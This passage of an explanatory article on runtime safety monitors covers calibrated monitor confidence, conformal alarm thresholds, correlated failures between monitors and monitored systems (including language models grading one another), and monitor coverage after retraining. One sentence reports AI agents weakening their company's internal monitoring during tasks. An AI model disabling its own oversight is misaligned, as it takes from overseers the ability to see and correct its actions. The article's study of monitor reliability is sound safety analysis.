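| Car | Fitted combination | 0.76 | 12.9 | −1.8 |
| Underwater vehicle | First alone | 0.80 | 11.1 | 31.6 |
| Underwater vehicle | Second alone | 0.66 | 23.9 | 31.7 |
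| Underwater vehicle | Product of the two | 0.82 | 10.7 | 18.4 |
| Underwater vehicle | Fitted combination | 0.83 | 7.9 | 14.3 |

Multiplying the two reports clearly helped with the car. With the underwater vehicle, it reduced the worst overstatement but otherwise did little better than the first monitor alone. The fitted combination used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to learn how to weigh the two reports. It overstated safety less, but fitting it requires recordings of both monitors running together, so different teams can't develop their monitors separately.

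The assumptions were well chosen, because the car was safe in only 18% of the cases where they failed, and the vehicle in only 6%. But with an overstatement of 18 points, a reported 95% could correspond to an actual 77%. That error is far too large for a decision that depends on whether the chance of danger is above 0.1%.

Ruchkin and colleagues then penalised overconfidence more heavily during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, the product no longer overstated safety in any band. For the car, the worst overstatement fell only from 18.0 to 17.6 points. The second monitor had become more cautious on average but more overconfident when it reported confidence above 90%, where overconfidence matters most. The researchers suggest using this kind of monitor for early warnings, not for the final decision about safety.

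### Setting an alarm threshold with conformal prediction

Many learned monitors produce a score that isn't a probability. Conformal prediction can set an alarm threshold on such a score with a guaranteed error rate, whether or not the score is calibrated. *SAFE*, the failure detector for robots, uses it to set the threshold at which its failure score triggers an alarm.

A simplified version works as follows. Engineers record 99 successful runs that the detector didn't train on, which are the calibration set. For each run, they note the highest failure score the detector gave. Suppose they can accept a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the score in position

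*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where *n* is the number of runs and α is the accepted error rate. Here *k* is 95, so the detector raises an alarm when a new run's score exceeds the 95th score on the list.

The guarantee holds because the score of a new successful run, if the run comes from the same conditions as the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score can exceed the threshold only if it is among the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. *SAFE* uses a threshold that changes over the course of a task, set so that a successful run stays below it from start to finish with the chosen probability.

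This guarantee does not limit missed hazards. A detector with a useless score would keep its false alarms below 5% and miss nearly every failure. To limit missed hazards, engineers need a calibration set of failures. With 99 failed runs, they could set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score and miss at most 5% of new failures. To limit misses to 0.1%, they would need at least 999 failures, and nobody could collect that many real crashes for a driving model.

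An alarm from a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can be far less than 95% likely to be right. If one run in 100 fails and the detector catches every failure, it will raise about five false alarms for each real one. The chance of failure after an alarm is then about 17%, which is the number to compare with the cost threshold.

The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs. If engineers calibrate the detector in a bright laboratory and then move the robot to a dim warehouse, the 5% guarantee no longer applies. Even when the conditions match, it covers only the average false-alarm rate. If 80% of runs take place in bright light and 20% in dim light, false-alarm rates of 1% in bright light and 21% in dim light would satisfy it. Engineers can calibrate separately for each condition, but they then need enough runs in each one.

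Bensalem and colleagues outline a monitor whose guarantee depends on the input. It groups a network's past decisions by the similarity of its internal activity and draws a box around each group. It accepts a new decision that falls in a box of good decisions and rejects one that falls in a box of bad ones. Engineers can estimate an error rate for each box. For example, if the network was wrong on 10 of 1,000 new test inputs in a box, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that its error rate there is below about 4.9%. Inputs outside every box need separate treatment, and Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two cases into one guarantee to future work.

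### Reliability in fog and in clear weather

In August 2026, Herd, Kelly and Trapp objected in *CUBICS* that runtime monitors typically give a signal such as "constraint violated/not violated" without quantifying the probability of failure, and that they usually don't account for how often each kind of situation occurs. Their method estimates a component's reliability separately for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night.

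The estimate starts from counts. If a component has succeeded *r* times and failed *s* times in a situation, then with the settings they used, its estimated reliability is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

and the uncertainty attached to this estimate is 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2). With no data, reliability is 50% and uncertainty is 1. As data accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks towards zero.

Herd and colleagues applied this to a neural network that finds people in images taken from cars.

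| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated reliability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure looks precise, but the detection rate is much lower in fog at dawn or dusk. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates into one, the average was still 65.3%, but the uncertainty was 21 times as large as when they pooled the data. CUBICS also avoids drawing strong conclusions from very few cases. The network missed the only truck in fog at night, so a plain count would give a detection rate of 0%, whereas CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67.

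A car could use CUBICS's estimates when deciding how to drive, although CUBICS isn't itself a runtime monitor because it doesn't judge individual images. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance of a pedestrian in the car's path. The chance that a pedestrian is there and the network misses them is then 0.07% in clear daylight and 0.15% in fog at dawn. If the threshold for intervening is 0.1%, the car should carry on in daylight and intervene in fog, even if the camera images look equally empty.

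The car would have to recognise the fog. When the situation is unclear, CUBICS divides the evidence, so that if fog is 80% likely, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 of a miss in clear weather. To test the effect of outright mistakes, Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day results into the fog category. Even small amounts made the network look noticeably more reliable in fog, because there were few real fog results to outweigh them.

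There are other limits. Missing a distant, half-hidden person counts as much as missing someone directly in front of the car, so 65% is not the detection rate for the people who matter most. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, many of which would have almost no data. Old results also keep their full weight, so the estimates may be out of date if the network's performance changes.

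### NVIDIA's two driving systems

NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to carmakers, includes uncertainty in its design for choosing between two driving systems. A diagram in the product brief for its Halos safety system (NVIDIA, 2025) shows a single end-to-end model that plans directly from sensor data and a modular system with separate perception, prediction and planning. It also shows elements labelled "Anomalies and Uncertainty" and "Safety Guardrails". The car's controls receive either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan".

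In its vehicle safety report, NVIDIA recommends combining generative AI with good estimates of uncertainty and with guardrails. It is also exploring models that predict how a scene will develop, to work out which anomalies call for a fail-safe response and which the car can ignore. This follows the same logic as the cost threshold, because an object on the pavement may be very unusual and still not worth braking for.

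Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, outlined a similar design at the CES trade show in January 2026. According to Constellation Research, he said the full design included NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving model, a "policy and safety evaluator" and a classical driving system. An NVIDIA post from June 2026, which Self Driving Cars 360 reprinted as *For Robotaxis, Safety Must Be Built In, Not Bolted On*, describes the guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions".

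The product brief doesn't specify whether the uncertainty is a probability or a simple flag, or how much uncertainty triggers the fallback plan. Rule-based guardrails would work with either, since a fixed rule can compare a learned probability with a threshold.

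## The case for a monitor that gives only a verdict

If a car's monitor reports a 2% chance of danger, another part of the car has to determine whether 2% is enough to brake. A monitor that gives only a verdict makes that decision itself. Four main arguments support this simpler design, and each has a counterargument.

### Where the threshold sits

An emergency brake is either applied or it isn't, so the system needs a threshold between the sensor and the brakes. In the LiDAR check, the threshold is the 10-degree limit on changes in slope, which is part of the monitor and covered by the detection proof. If the check sent out a number instead, engineers could still prove that it computed the number correctly, but this would no longer show that the car brakes. They would also have to verify whatever reads the number, which may be a larger program that nobody has checked as strictly.

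A small mistake in interpreting the monitor's number can be dangerous. Suppose the monitor sends 0.02 to mean a 2% risk, but the receiving program reads it as 0.02%. If the car brakes only when the risk exceeds 0.1%, it will keep driving at 20 times the acceptable risk.

But comparing a confidence score with a threshold takes one line of code, and engineers can put that line in a small component that they verify as carefully as the monitor. Keeping the threshold inside the monitor doesn't help if another component can discard the verdict, as when the warning computer on an Airbus A340 disregarded a low-fuel alarm. Every component between the sensor and the brakes needs the same scrutiny, whether it passes on a verdict or a confidence score.

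A threshold that changes with the traffic, as the cost-based rule requires, is harder to verify because the car must also estimate the traffic correctly. Littlewood and Rushby want designers to choose thresholds as part of the safety case, where they can weigh the consequences of acting and not acting. They warn that these choices can matter far more than whether the monitor's program is perfect.

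### One more model output

Engineers add a monitor because they can't trust every output of a neural network. If a second network estimates how much to trust the first, its estimate is also a network output, so by the same reasoning it needs its own monitor, and so on without end. The worry has some basis, since Ruchkin and colleagues' combined monitor for the simulated car still overstated safety even after they penalised overconfidence.

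*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) contrasts detectors that threshold a confidence score with detectors that test whether a network's internal activity falls inside a recorded region. Whether a point lies inside a region is a fact that needs no calibration, although the regions may still predict the network's errors poorly.

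But hiding a confidence score doesn't make a verdict more reliable. A learned monitor that computes a score of 0.93 and reports only "safe" relies on that score as much as one that displays it. Engineers can check reported confidence against what happened on recorded drives, so they don't need a second monitor to check it and a third to check the second. Like tests of a learned monitor's verdicts, these checks apply only to conditions similar to those tested.

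The argument is stronger against adding a learned confidence estimate to a proved check. Suppose a network cancels the LiDAR check's alarm whenever the network rates the obstacle as probably noise, and it wrongly cancels one alarm in 1,000. The combined monitor misses those hazards, so engineers can no longer claim that it is possibly perfect. They can avoid this by letting the estimate add caution, for example by slowing the car earlier, but never cancel braking.

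### Doubt about a proved check

A neural network is more reliable on some inputs than on others, so its confidence can usefully vary. A check that has been proved correct seems different. Littlewood and Rushby use a single probability, for every demand, that its design contains a fault. A monitor that displayed this probability beside its verdicts would show the same number whether the road was clear or blocked.

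On this view, the doubt belongs in the safety case, where assessors can examine it before the car goes on the road. In the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, assessors attach confidence to a claim and list its "defeaters", which are reasons why the claim might not be supported. For example, a claim might be that the LiDAR check detects every half-metre obstacle within its range. A recording in which it missed one would be a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the claim is false. If all the test recordings came from clear weather, that would be an undercutting defeater, which casts doubt on the claim without showing it to be false. Bloomfield and colleagues regard calculating the combined effect of such doubts as a research topic, and in many situations they expect a judgement in words, such as "adequate".

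Littlewood and Rushby concede a point that weakens this argument. A proof can show that a monitor detects a stated condition, but not that the condition always means danger. On Flight 903, the monitor checked for faults in an avionics bus, a data link between the aircraft's electronic systems, by testing whether the data were physically plausible. It treated a roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of a fault, but the aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The monitor met its specification, yet it triggered a reset that blanked the displays.

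Littlewood and Rushby apply "perfect" to the monitor but not to the condition it checks. How well the condition tracks the real event "varies from one demand to another", so they measure it as a reliability. For example, suppose that in ordinary flight, faulty data exceed the roll limit once in 100,000 hours and real rolls exceed it once in ten million. An alarm is then 99% likely to be caused by faulty data. Now suppose that one stall in ten produces a real roll above the limit. The chance of a data fault in any given minute is still only about one in six million, so an alarm during a stall is almost certainly false, although the program and its proof haven't changed. Even a monitor proved correct could therefore usefully report its confidence, if it has the information to distinguish a stall from ordinary flight.

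Instead of reporting it, Littlewood and Rushby would look for a condition that tracks the event more closely. For Flight 903, their suggestions include checksums, which are extra values sent with the data to reveal corruption. They conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong design for that system. A better condition may not always be available. In fog, the absence of an alarm from the LiDAR check is less reliable, and no change to the slope rule would restore the sensor's range.

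### People who ignore weak alarms

The fourth argument is that people who learn that an alarm is usually false may stop responding to it, even when it is true.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this on 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students did calculations while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, and they had to choose which ones to repair. They couldn't inspect the containers themselves. Every version of the system flagged the same number of containers, 68, but the versions differed in how much they revealed:

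- The plain version gave one kind of alarm, which was right 43% of the time.
- The three-stage version gave 16 alarms that were right 88% of the time and 52 warnings that were right 29% of the time.
- The four-stage version gave the same 16 alarms, 18 stronger warnings that were right half the time, and 34 weaker ones that were right 18% of the time.

With both versions, the students responded to all 16 alarms. With the three-stage version, they responded to only 12 of the 52 warnings. With the four-stage version, they responded to 12 of the stronger warnings and just one of the weaker ones. The last three columns of the table are estimates that combine these responses with how often each signal was right.

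| Version | Signals acted on | Faulty containers repaired | Faulty containers flagged but ignored | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38 of 68 | 16 | 13 | 22 |
| Three-stage | 28 of 68 | 17 | 12 | 11 |
| Four-stage | 29 of 68 | 20 | 9 | 9 |

Wiczorek and colleagues found that both graded versions led to fewer wrong decisions, mainly because the students made fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly. The students mostly ignored the three-stage version's warnings, which included about half of the faulty containers it flagged.

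A follow-up by Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) added a plain alarm with a stricter threshold, which was right 69% of the time. It was designed to stay silent for about seven of the 30 faulty containers. Participants still missed fewer faulty containers with it than with any other version, because they acted on nearly every alarm. This result favours a plain verdict, but faults were far more common in the study than in most real plants. When faults are rare, even a strict alarm may be wrong most of the time.

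Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared plain and graded advice for people looking for weapons in images of baggage. When the automated aid was right 90% of the time, people were better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones with plain advice. With graded advice, they did worse on average than the aid would have done alone. At 70% and 80% reliability, the difference was not significant. Only six people were tested at each reliability level, so the results are weak evidence either way.

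Ignoring a weak warning can also be the right choice. In the chemical plant experiment, students lost two points for a missed fault and two for a needless repair. With equal penalties, it makes sense to act only on a warning that is more than 50% likely to be correct, so the students were right to ignore most of the warnings that had a 29% chance of being correct. The experiment doesn't show what they would have done if a missed fault had lost them 999 times as many points as a needless repair.

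This argument applies less when the monitor reports to a machine. A braking program can apply a 0.1% threshold every time, even after a hundred false warnings. Engineers can therefore send a probability to the program and a plain alarm to the driver.

### "Inconclusive" as a third verdict

A monitor can indicate that the evidence settles nothing without giving a probability. Runtime verification, a field of computer science that checks running programs against formal rules, has a precise way to do this. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give exact definitions of the three verdicts that Bollig lists, based on every way the run could continue:

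- "True" means that the rule will be satisfied whatever happens next.
- "False" means that nothing that happens next can satisfy the rule.
- "Inconclusive" means that some continuations satisfy the rule and others don't.

One example is the rule "not *p* until *init*", which forbids an event *p* before a program has called its start-up function. The same rule could forbid a robot arm from moving until its safety gate has locked.

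Suppose the power has come on and nothing else has happened yet. The gate may lock or the arm may move next, so the verdict is "inconclusive". If the arm moves first, the verdict becomes "false", and locking the gate afterwards can't change it. If the gate locks first, the verdict becomes "true", and the arm can then move freely without breaking this rule. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report the rule as satisfied or broken as soon as the power came on, and either answer would be misleading.

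Bauer and colleagues show how to turn such a rule into a monitor automatically. For this rule, the monitor needs only three states: waiting, satisfied and broken. It gives its final verdict at the first event that determines whether the rule is satisfied or broken.

"Inconclusive" means exactly that the rule could still be either satisfied or violated. Unlike a low confidence score, it needs no calibration, and a monitor that has been proved correct can return it without weakening the proof. But it doesn't indicate which outcome is more likely. Some versions of runtime verification add "possibly true" and "possibly false", based on what has happened so far, but these aren't probabilities either.

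For some rules, the monitor's verdict is always "inconclusive". One such rule is "Every request is eventually granted", because a late grant may still arrive and a new request may always follow. If engineers add a deadline, such as two seconds, the monitor can return "false" as soon as a request has waited too long.

### Boxes that overlap

A network that recognises images has no such rule to check, so Wu and colleagues derive a third verdict from its past behaviour. Like Bensalem and colleagues, they draw boxes for each class, some around the internal activity from correct decisions and others around that from incorrect ones. In operation, the monitor looks up the boxes for the class the network has chosen.

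| Inside a "correct" box? | Inside an "incorrect" box? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Accept |
| Yes | Yes | Uncertainty |
| No | Yes | Reject |
| No | No | Reject |

The paper's small example has two neurons. Four correctly classified inputs give outputs of about (0.08, 0.06), (0.22, 0.16), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71), and two wrongly classified inputs give (0.29, 0.28) and (0.39, 0.38). A single box around the four correct points also contains both incorrect points. A new input that gives (0.35, 0.33) would fall inside both this box and the box around the incorrect points, so the monitor's verdict would be "uncertainty".

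Wu and colleagues avoid this by sorting the correct points into two clusters and drawing a small box around each. The overlap disappears, and the monitor would now reject the input at (0.35, 0.33). It would also reject an input at (0.58, 0.56), which the single large box would have accepted even though it is not close to any recorded point.

The "resolution" in the method's name measures how much empty space the large box contains. The program divides the large box into a grid of equal cells and counts how many the smaller boxes touch. In another example with five points, two small boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, so 72% of the cells lie outside them.

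Frequent "uncertainty" verdicts mean that the boxes separate correct and incorrect behaviour badly. This may be because the boxes are too large, or because the network responds in much the same way to images it gets right and wrong. Engineers can investigate by shrinking the boxes. If the boxes for correct and incorrect behaviour still overlap, the network is probably the cause. But if engineers shrink the boxes until each contains a single training example, the overlap will almost certainly vanish, and the monitor will reject nearly everything new.

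Rare "uncertainty" verdicts don't mean that "accept" is safe. Wu and colleagues tested 480 monitors on a network that reads handwritten digits, using 10,000 images of digits and 10,000 of clothing. In most cases, "uncertainty" either never occurred or disappeared when the boxes were smaller. Yet monitors with large boxes accepted many images they should have rejected. One possible reason for the lack of overlap between boxes is that the network misread only about 144 of its 60,000 training images, which left few errors from which to draw the "incorrect" boxes.

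### What to do when the monitor is undecided

Neither method determines what the system should do next. Bauer and colleagues limit runtime verification to detection, and Wu and colleagues leave the response to abnormal inputs for future work.

For the robot arm, the right response to an "inconclusive" verdict depends on what the verdict controls. If it controls power to the motor, "inconclusive" should keep the power off, since the arm may move only once the gate has locked. If it controls an emergency shutdown, "inconclusive" should not trigger one, or the robot would shut down as soon as someone switched it on.

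A moving car can wait only briefly for more evidence. Suppose the LiDAR check could return "undecided" for a few scattered reflections 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. With the brakes from the 2022 simulation, the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so it has about one second before it must brake. At ten readings a second, the check gets about nine more readings in that time. Easing off the throttle would give it slightly longer. If the verdict is still "undecided" when the car must brake, the car has to treat it as "unsafe".

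Waiting won't help if further readings add nothing new. In that case, the car can consult another sensor or slow down, and a software agent can pause and ask a person. Developers also need to limit how often the monitor is undecided, because a monitor could avoid every error by always reporting "undecided", which would make it useless.

Developers need to know how often undecided cases turn out to be dangerous before they can choose the response. If tests show that 3% of them do, slowing down would be the best response under the costs in the earlier example. The monitor still reports no probability, but the developers have used one to decide how the car should respond to "undecided". If the car could only carry on or stop, they would have to assign "undecided" to one of those actions, and having a third verdict would not change what the car does.

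## Do the monitor and the monitored system fail on the same inputs?

A monitor that misses one hazard in 1,000 is of little use if the driving model misses the same hazards. A mathematical model from the 1980s explains why two components tend to fail on the same inputs even when they share nothing. Experiments on programs, language models and a simulated car have measured how much such failures overlap.

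### How hard inputs cause joint failures

Darkness, rain and half-hidden objects make almost any detector more likely to fail, so two detectors built by separate teams can fail together even if they share no parts. Eckhardt and Lee modeled this effect in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller extended their model in 1989. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) applies it to a reactor with two shutdown systems. The same analysis applies to a driving model, A, and its monitor, B.

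Divide the inputs into types. Let *f* be the share of inputs that belong to a given type, and let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that A and B fail on an input of that type. Assume that within a type, a failure of A makes a failure of B no more likely. The probability that both fail on a random input is then *f* × *a* × *b*, added up over all the types, and this sum equals

P(both fail) = *pA* × *pB* + Cov(*a*, *b*)

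Here *pA* and *pB* are the overall failure rates of the two components, whereas for Sizewell B *pB* was a probability of imperfection. The covariance, Cov(*a*, *b*), is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard. A system and its monitor exchange no information, and each fails on a tenth of the hard inputs, independently of the other, and on no other inputs. Each then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of all inputs, or one in 1,000. Both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all inputs, or one in 10,000. This is 100 times the one in a million given by multiplying their overall failure rates, because both fail only on hard inputs.

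The covariance is zero if difficulty doesn't affect one of the components. A monitor that failed only by randomly losing one message in 1,000 would miss hard and easy inputs equally often, and joint failures would happen once in a million inputs. Covariance can also be negative. If A and B each had trouble only with a different 1% of inputs, they would never fail together. Negative covariance is impossible in Eckhardt and Lee's original model, where each input is as hard for one component as for the other. Littlewood and Miller allowed for components built by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard.

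Pairing a LiDAR check with a camera-based network may help because the two can fail on different inputs. A grey car in front of a grey wall is hard to make out in an image, but LiDAR measures the distance to it directly. Fog, however, is hard for both sensors.

Engineers seldom know how a neural network's failure rate varies between types of input. Bishop and colleagues show that engineers can still calculate an upper limit on joint failures if they know how the failure rate of a second component, such as a monitor, varies. The calculation uses the worst case, in which the network fails where the second component is weakest. Suppose that dense fog makes up 1% of driving, and that a monitor misses 50% of obstacles in fog and 0.01% otherwise. The network misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall. If all of the network's misses happen in fog, both miss the same obstacle one time in 2,000. Multiplying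 their overall miss rates would give about one in 200,000.

The limit is pessimistic, but engineers can use it to decide what to fix. If the car never drove in dense fog, the limit would fall to one in ten million. That figure depends on the check being equally reliable throughout the remaining conditions. Bishop and colleagues warn that their limit is too optimistic if failure rates vary within a type.

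### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million test cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

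Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

The overlap in failures varied greatly between pairs of programs. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a particular program from the University of California failed all of those tests too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. Another Californian program failed 260 tests but shared none of those failures with any Virginia program, which is consistent with independence. An average over many pairs is therefore a poor guide to how much the failures of the pair an engineer has built will overlap.

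About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. One method is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The LiDAR braking check is also hand-written geometry, so giving it to a separate team would not rule out mistakes of this kind, but a proof that covers every case would.

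Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. The experiment does have limits. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little experience outside their degrees, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other applications.

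The experiment's main limitation as evidence about monitors is that all 27 programs did the same job. A braking check does a different and much easier job than a driving model, so different inputs may be hard for it. The experiment is more like using a second neural network to look for the same pedestrians as the first.

Joint failures can be much more common than independence would predict and still be rare. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) draws on this experiment and a later one with thousands of programs, and concludes that adding a second, different program reduces the failure rate by a factor of 10 to 100 on average. Two components that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would then fail together between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby also think it unfair to read the experiments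 as evidence against diversity. The experiments do show that its benefit can't be calculated by multiplying the failure rates.

Multiplying two components' failure rates gives their joint failure rate only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems require. If two components each fail once in 100,000 inputs, independence predicts one joint failure in ten billion. Even showing that the true rate is below one in a billion, ten times the predicted rate, would take about three billion tests without a joint failure.

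### Language models that make the same mistakes

Two neural networks can fail on the same inputs because they learned from the same data, rather than because they misread a specification, as two programmers might. If a driving model and its monitor are trained on the same images, and none shows an overturned lorry, both may handle one poorly. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend different training data, network designs and development tools.

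Language models offer the best chance to measure how much such differences help, because hundreds of them have answered the same public test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
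|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than company. An increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement, and pairs in which both models were accurate agreed even more. Choosing a monitor from a different company therefore removes only a small part of the overlap, and choosing a more accurate monitor may add some back.

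Models from different companies can also be closely related. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two.

More recent results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and failed independently, their majority vote would be right on 99.6% of questions.

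At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the models differed. Voting wasted these differences, but a monitor might be able to use them, because it only has to detect that something may be wrong. An alarm that went off whenever any of the 15 disagreed would miss an error only if all 15 made it. It would also raise many false alarms, because it would go off whenever the monitored model was right and any other model was wrong.

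*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured errors in forecasts instead of test answers. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. If the three models were equally accurate, averaging their forecasts would reduce the mean squared error by about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it a low probability.

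These studies measure something slightly different from the covariance model, which counts how often two components fail on the same input, whatever answers they give. The answers matter if a monitor solves the problem itself and compares results. Suppose the monitor also fails on half of the inputs the monitored model gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on a third of those shared failures, the monitor misses 17% of the model's errors. At Helm's 60% it misses 30%, and at the 87% from the Colombian questions it misses 44%.

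Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model to grade others. The grader marked wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answers were mistaken. For a monitor, accepting a wrong answer means missing a hazard, and rejecting a right one means raising a false alarm.

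None of these papers tested a safety monitor. Judging whether a command could delete important files is a different task from writing the command, so a monitor's errors may overlap less with the agent's. Still, the results show that having a different developer is weak evidence of independence, so someone has to measure the overlap on the task in question.

Different models can still fail together if they depend on the same sensor, as the gate and the agent did in Xia's power-grid simulation. Littlewood and Rushby's common-cause term *C* covers such failures. Outsiders can't estimate *C* for Waymo's validation layer without knowing what the layer shares with the driving software.

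### A low-fuel warning that never reached the crew

A monitor can detect a danger and still fail if another component discards its alarm. This happened on 8 February 2005 on a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340 (G-VATL) flying from Hong Kong to London, according to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*.

Each of the aircraft's four engines drew fuel from its own wing tank. Two computers managed the fuel, one in control and the other in reserve. During the flight, the computer in control refilled the engTanks from the aircraft's other tanks. About three hours after take-off, that computer's outputs failed, which stopped both the refilling and the warnings that should have alerted the crew. The reserve computer didn't take over, probably because earlier faults had given it a lower health rating than the failed computer.

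Almost eight hours later, one engine ran out of fuel. Twelve minutes later, a second began to lose power, and the crew kept it running by opening valves that let the engines share fuel. They landed in Amsterdam on three engines. When the first engine stopped, the aircraft was still carrying about 27 tonnes of fuel, but too little of it was in the tanks where it was needed.

Units called fuel data concentrators generated a separate low-fuel signal when the fuel in either of the two tanks that ran dry fell to somewhere between 704 and 840 kg. But the flight warning computer, which decides what to show the crew, used this signal only if both fuel computers had failed. The reserve computer was still sending fuel quantities, so the warning computer treated it as working and disregarded the signal. The rule did not cover a partial failure in which neither fuel computer raised the alarm.

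A check inside the controlling computer also failed. It calculated the fuel quantity by a different method and should have shut the computer down when no warning went out, but software errors prevented the shutdown.

The investigators recommended that the separate signal always trigger a warning, whatever the condition of the other fuel systems. Airbus added wiring from the concentrators to the warning computer and changed its software so that either source could set off the warning. European rules at the time required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters, but not on large airliners. The change adds another way for a faulty sensor to cause a false warning, but a needless check of the fuel tanks does far less harm than an engine that stops without warning.

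The monitored system can also directly undermine a monitor's authority. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened the company's internal monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### A safer driver in a more dangerous car

Retraining a driving model can make its monitor less effective, even if the monitor itself doesn't change and has its own sensor and direct control of the brakes. The monitor's coverage depends on which failures the model produces, and retraining changes those failures. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found no earlier research on how improving a learned component affects its monitor, so they ran an experiment, reported in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*.

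One study trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor had no learned components and used LiDAR, which the network did not use. It compared two consecutive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching each object, and triggered emergency braking if the remaining distance was too short.

The researchers combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations into 2,400 scenarios. At each stage of training, the network first drove every scenario without the monitor. The researchers then replayed each drive with the monitor running, but let it brake only during the last two seconds before a recorded crash. Otherwise, an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation, and they would not have learned whether the monitor could handle it.

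The table averages the results over the four levels of traffic.

| Training stage | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.174 |

The car was safer with the monitor than without it at every stage. But between stages 2 and 5, the network's own crash rate fell by 31% while the whole car's rose by 13%, with increases of between 4% and 18% at all four levels of traffic. An engineer who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it stayed the same would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre at stage 5, which is 39% too low.

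At stage 2, the monitor prevented about 0.45 crashes per kilometre and failed to prevent 0.15. At stage 5, it prevented 0.24 and failed to prevent 0.17. Training therefore mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented, while the crashes it failed to prevent became slightly more common.

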